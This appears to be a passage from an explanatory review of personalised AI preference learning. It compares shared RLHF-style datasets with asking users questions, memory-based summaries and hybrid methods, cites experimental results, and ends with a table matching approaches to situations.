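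The same argument applies to RLHF, however. InstructGPT's reward model also started from a pretrained language model, so it would be unfair to count the cost of pretraining against RLHF but not against GOOD. And although that old cost no longer affects the budget, the assistant still depends on the shared data, so asking questions hasn't replaced it.

Other people's data are also least informative about users with unusual preferences. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI models could infer simulated users' preferences from past conversations. The models were right 49% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype for someone of that background, 42% when it was neutral, and 33% when it went against the stereotype. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones.

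### Shared data first, then a few questions

Interactive methods already depend on shared data, so a developer can plan for both. The dataset covers what most people have in common, and the system can ask each user about whatever the dataset lacks about them.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, work out how much asking a new user questions can help. They first pool her comparisons with those of earlier users whose preferences resemble hers. Including more people reduces random error but risks adding some who want different things. They then ask her about the features on which the pooled data are weakest.

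Suppose baskets vary in ten features, and the pooled comparisons cover nine of them well but rarely vary the nuts. If ordinary comparisons are spread evenly over the features, only one in ten gives information about nuts, so one question aimed at nuts is worth about ten ordinary comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, with $d$ features and data this lopsided, a targeted answer can be worth up to $d$ ordinary comparisons. The advantage disappears when the data cover all the features equally well.

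In experiments on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, the combined method performed 88% better than one that learned only from the new user's answers and 58% better than a version that added randomly chosen comparisons. However, each method ran for 500 rounds of new questions, far more than most users would answer.

Some shared data may be enough for most of the benefit. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) found that personalised training progressed more slowly when it started without labels, but that a moderate number was enough for high performance.

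Newman and colleagues tested a way for robots to combine shared data with each user's corrections. They pretrained a neural network on demonstrations from 1,000 simulated users. For a new user, the network outputs a starting table of weights for where each object should go, and the robot adjusts the table whenever the user corrects it. If the robot puts the flour on the bottom shelf and the user moves it to the top, the weight for flour on the top shelf goes up and the weight for the bottom shelf goes down by the same amount. The user doesn't have to answer questions, because the robot learns from corrections she would have made anyway.

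With 25 objects and 25 places, the pretrained network chose the right place 41% of the time before any such updates, compared with 29% for a simple linear model trained on the same demonstrations. When the simulated user's preferences changed halfway through a test, the combined method lost the least accuracy. In the largest setting, though, a full network that kept retraining made better use of the new data and recovered faster.

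"Hybrid" can also describe training that alternates between learning from a fixed set of human feedback and restoring an agent's general ability to cooperate. *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train agents for Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. The game's score doesn't always match what a partner wants, since she may like making tomato soup even when onion soup would earn more points. The method is designed for cases where people can supply only a small amount of feedback in advance and can't play with the agent while it learns. Ma, Yu and colleagues report strong results across several styles of preference. Their method helps developers get more out of a small offline dataset, but the agent doesn't learn a new partner's goals by asking her or watching her play.

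### Remembering instead of asking again

An assistant with memory doesn't have to ask the same questions every session. In the count above, a user whose goals stay the same over 50 sessions would answer 20 questions instead of 1,000. She may not need to answer any if the assistant can infer her preferences from ordinary requests, such as a request to polish an email that mentions what she is cooking.

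Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to keep such a memory. It reads the user's conversations in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and, after each chunk, rewrites a summary of at most 2,048 tokens without access to her later questions. During training, the model was rewarded when the final summary helped it answer a question in the way that suited the user.

This model answered 55.2% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. A version that read the whole history of up to 32,000 tokens scored 53.8%, and GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. The summary uses a sixteenth as many input tokens per question as the full history. Creating it requires reading the history once and rewriting the summary eight times, so the saving probably starts after two or three questions.

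The user can read and correct the summary, as with a stored persona. But the model learned to write useful summaries from 18,000 shared training examples, so its efficiency again comes partly from shared data. The users and their conversations were also synthetic.

An assistant that relies on memory can make mistakes that it would avoid by asking the user. When the OpenAI models in the same study had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, they were right only 17.5% of the time, worse than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. If a user asks for help with a message to a vegan friend, the assistant may later suggest vegan cakes to the user. Accuracy was also somewhat lower for preferences that had changed (35% against 40%), although the results for these varied a lot.

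### Which approach suits which situation?

No published experiment seems to have compared a shared dataset with an interactive method using the same users and the same total human effort. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares methods under different labelling budgets, but all of them are ways of choosing comparisons for RLHF. Liu and colleagues come closer, but they count only the new user's answers as effort, not the comparisons collected from similar users. Any advice about when to use each approach therefore has to combine results from different experiments.

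Asking 50 people with unusual goals 20 questions each takes only 1,000 answers, so collecting a dataset of 200,000 comparisons for them alone could never be worthwhile. They still benefit from a model that someone else has paid to train, but it needs their own answers about what makes them unusual instead of guesses based on the average.

When a mistake would be serious, asking one more question is usually worth the interruption. In the assistance-game example, a wrong basket earned nothing, and the robot had to be 90% sure before delivering a basket without asking. If giving wheat to someone with coeliac disease is ten times as bad as the right basket is good, the threshold rises to about 99%. Data on what most people eat can't justify that much confidence, and eight comparisons between baskets are a poor substitute for asking her whether she has an allergy.

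Asking users about their preferences helps only if the questions are good. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to ask about preferences produced answers that suited the user less than a generic one. A shared dataset can help by showing which questions tend to matter.

| Situation | What the evidence favours | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Many users with similar goals | A shared dataset, with few questions or none | Fairly good: shared data supplied most of the gain in tests with real raters and with simulated users |
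| Few users with unusual goals | An existing model plus direct questions, not a new dataset | Moderate: models predict atypical preferences worst, but nobody has compared the two options directly |
| Goals that change between sessions | Shared data that cover the range of goals, updated from the user's corrections | Weak: the tests used simulated users, and models had some trouble with changed preferences |
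| Costly mistakes | A direct question about the danger before acting, whatever the dataset predicts | Mostly argument: these experiments didn't involve real harm |
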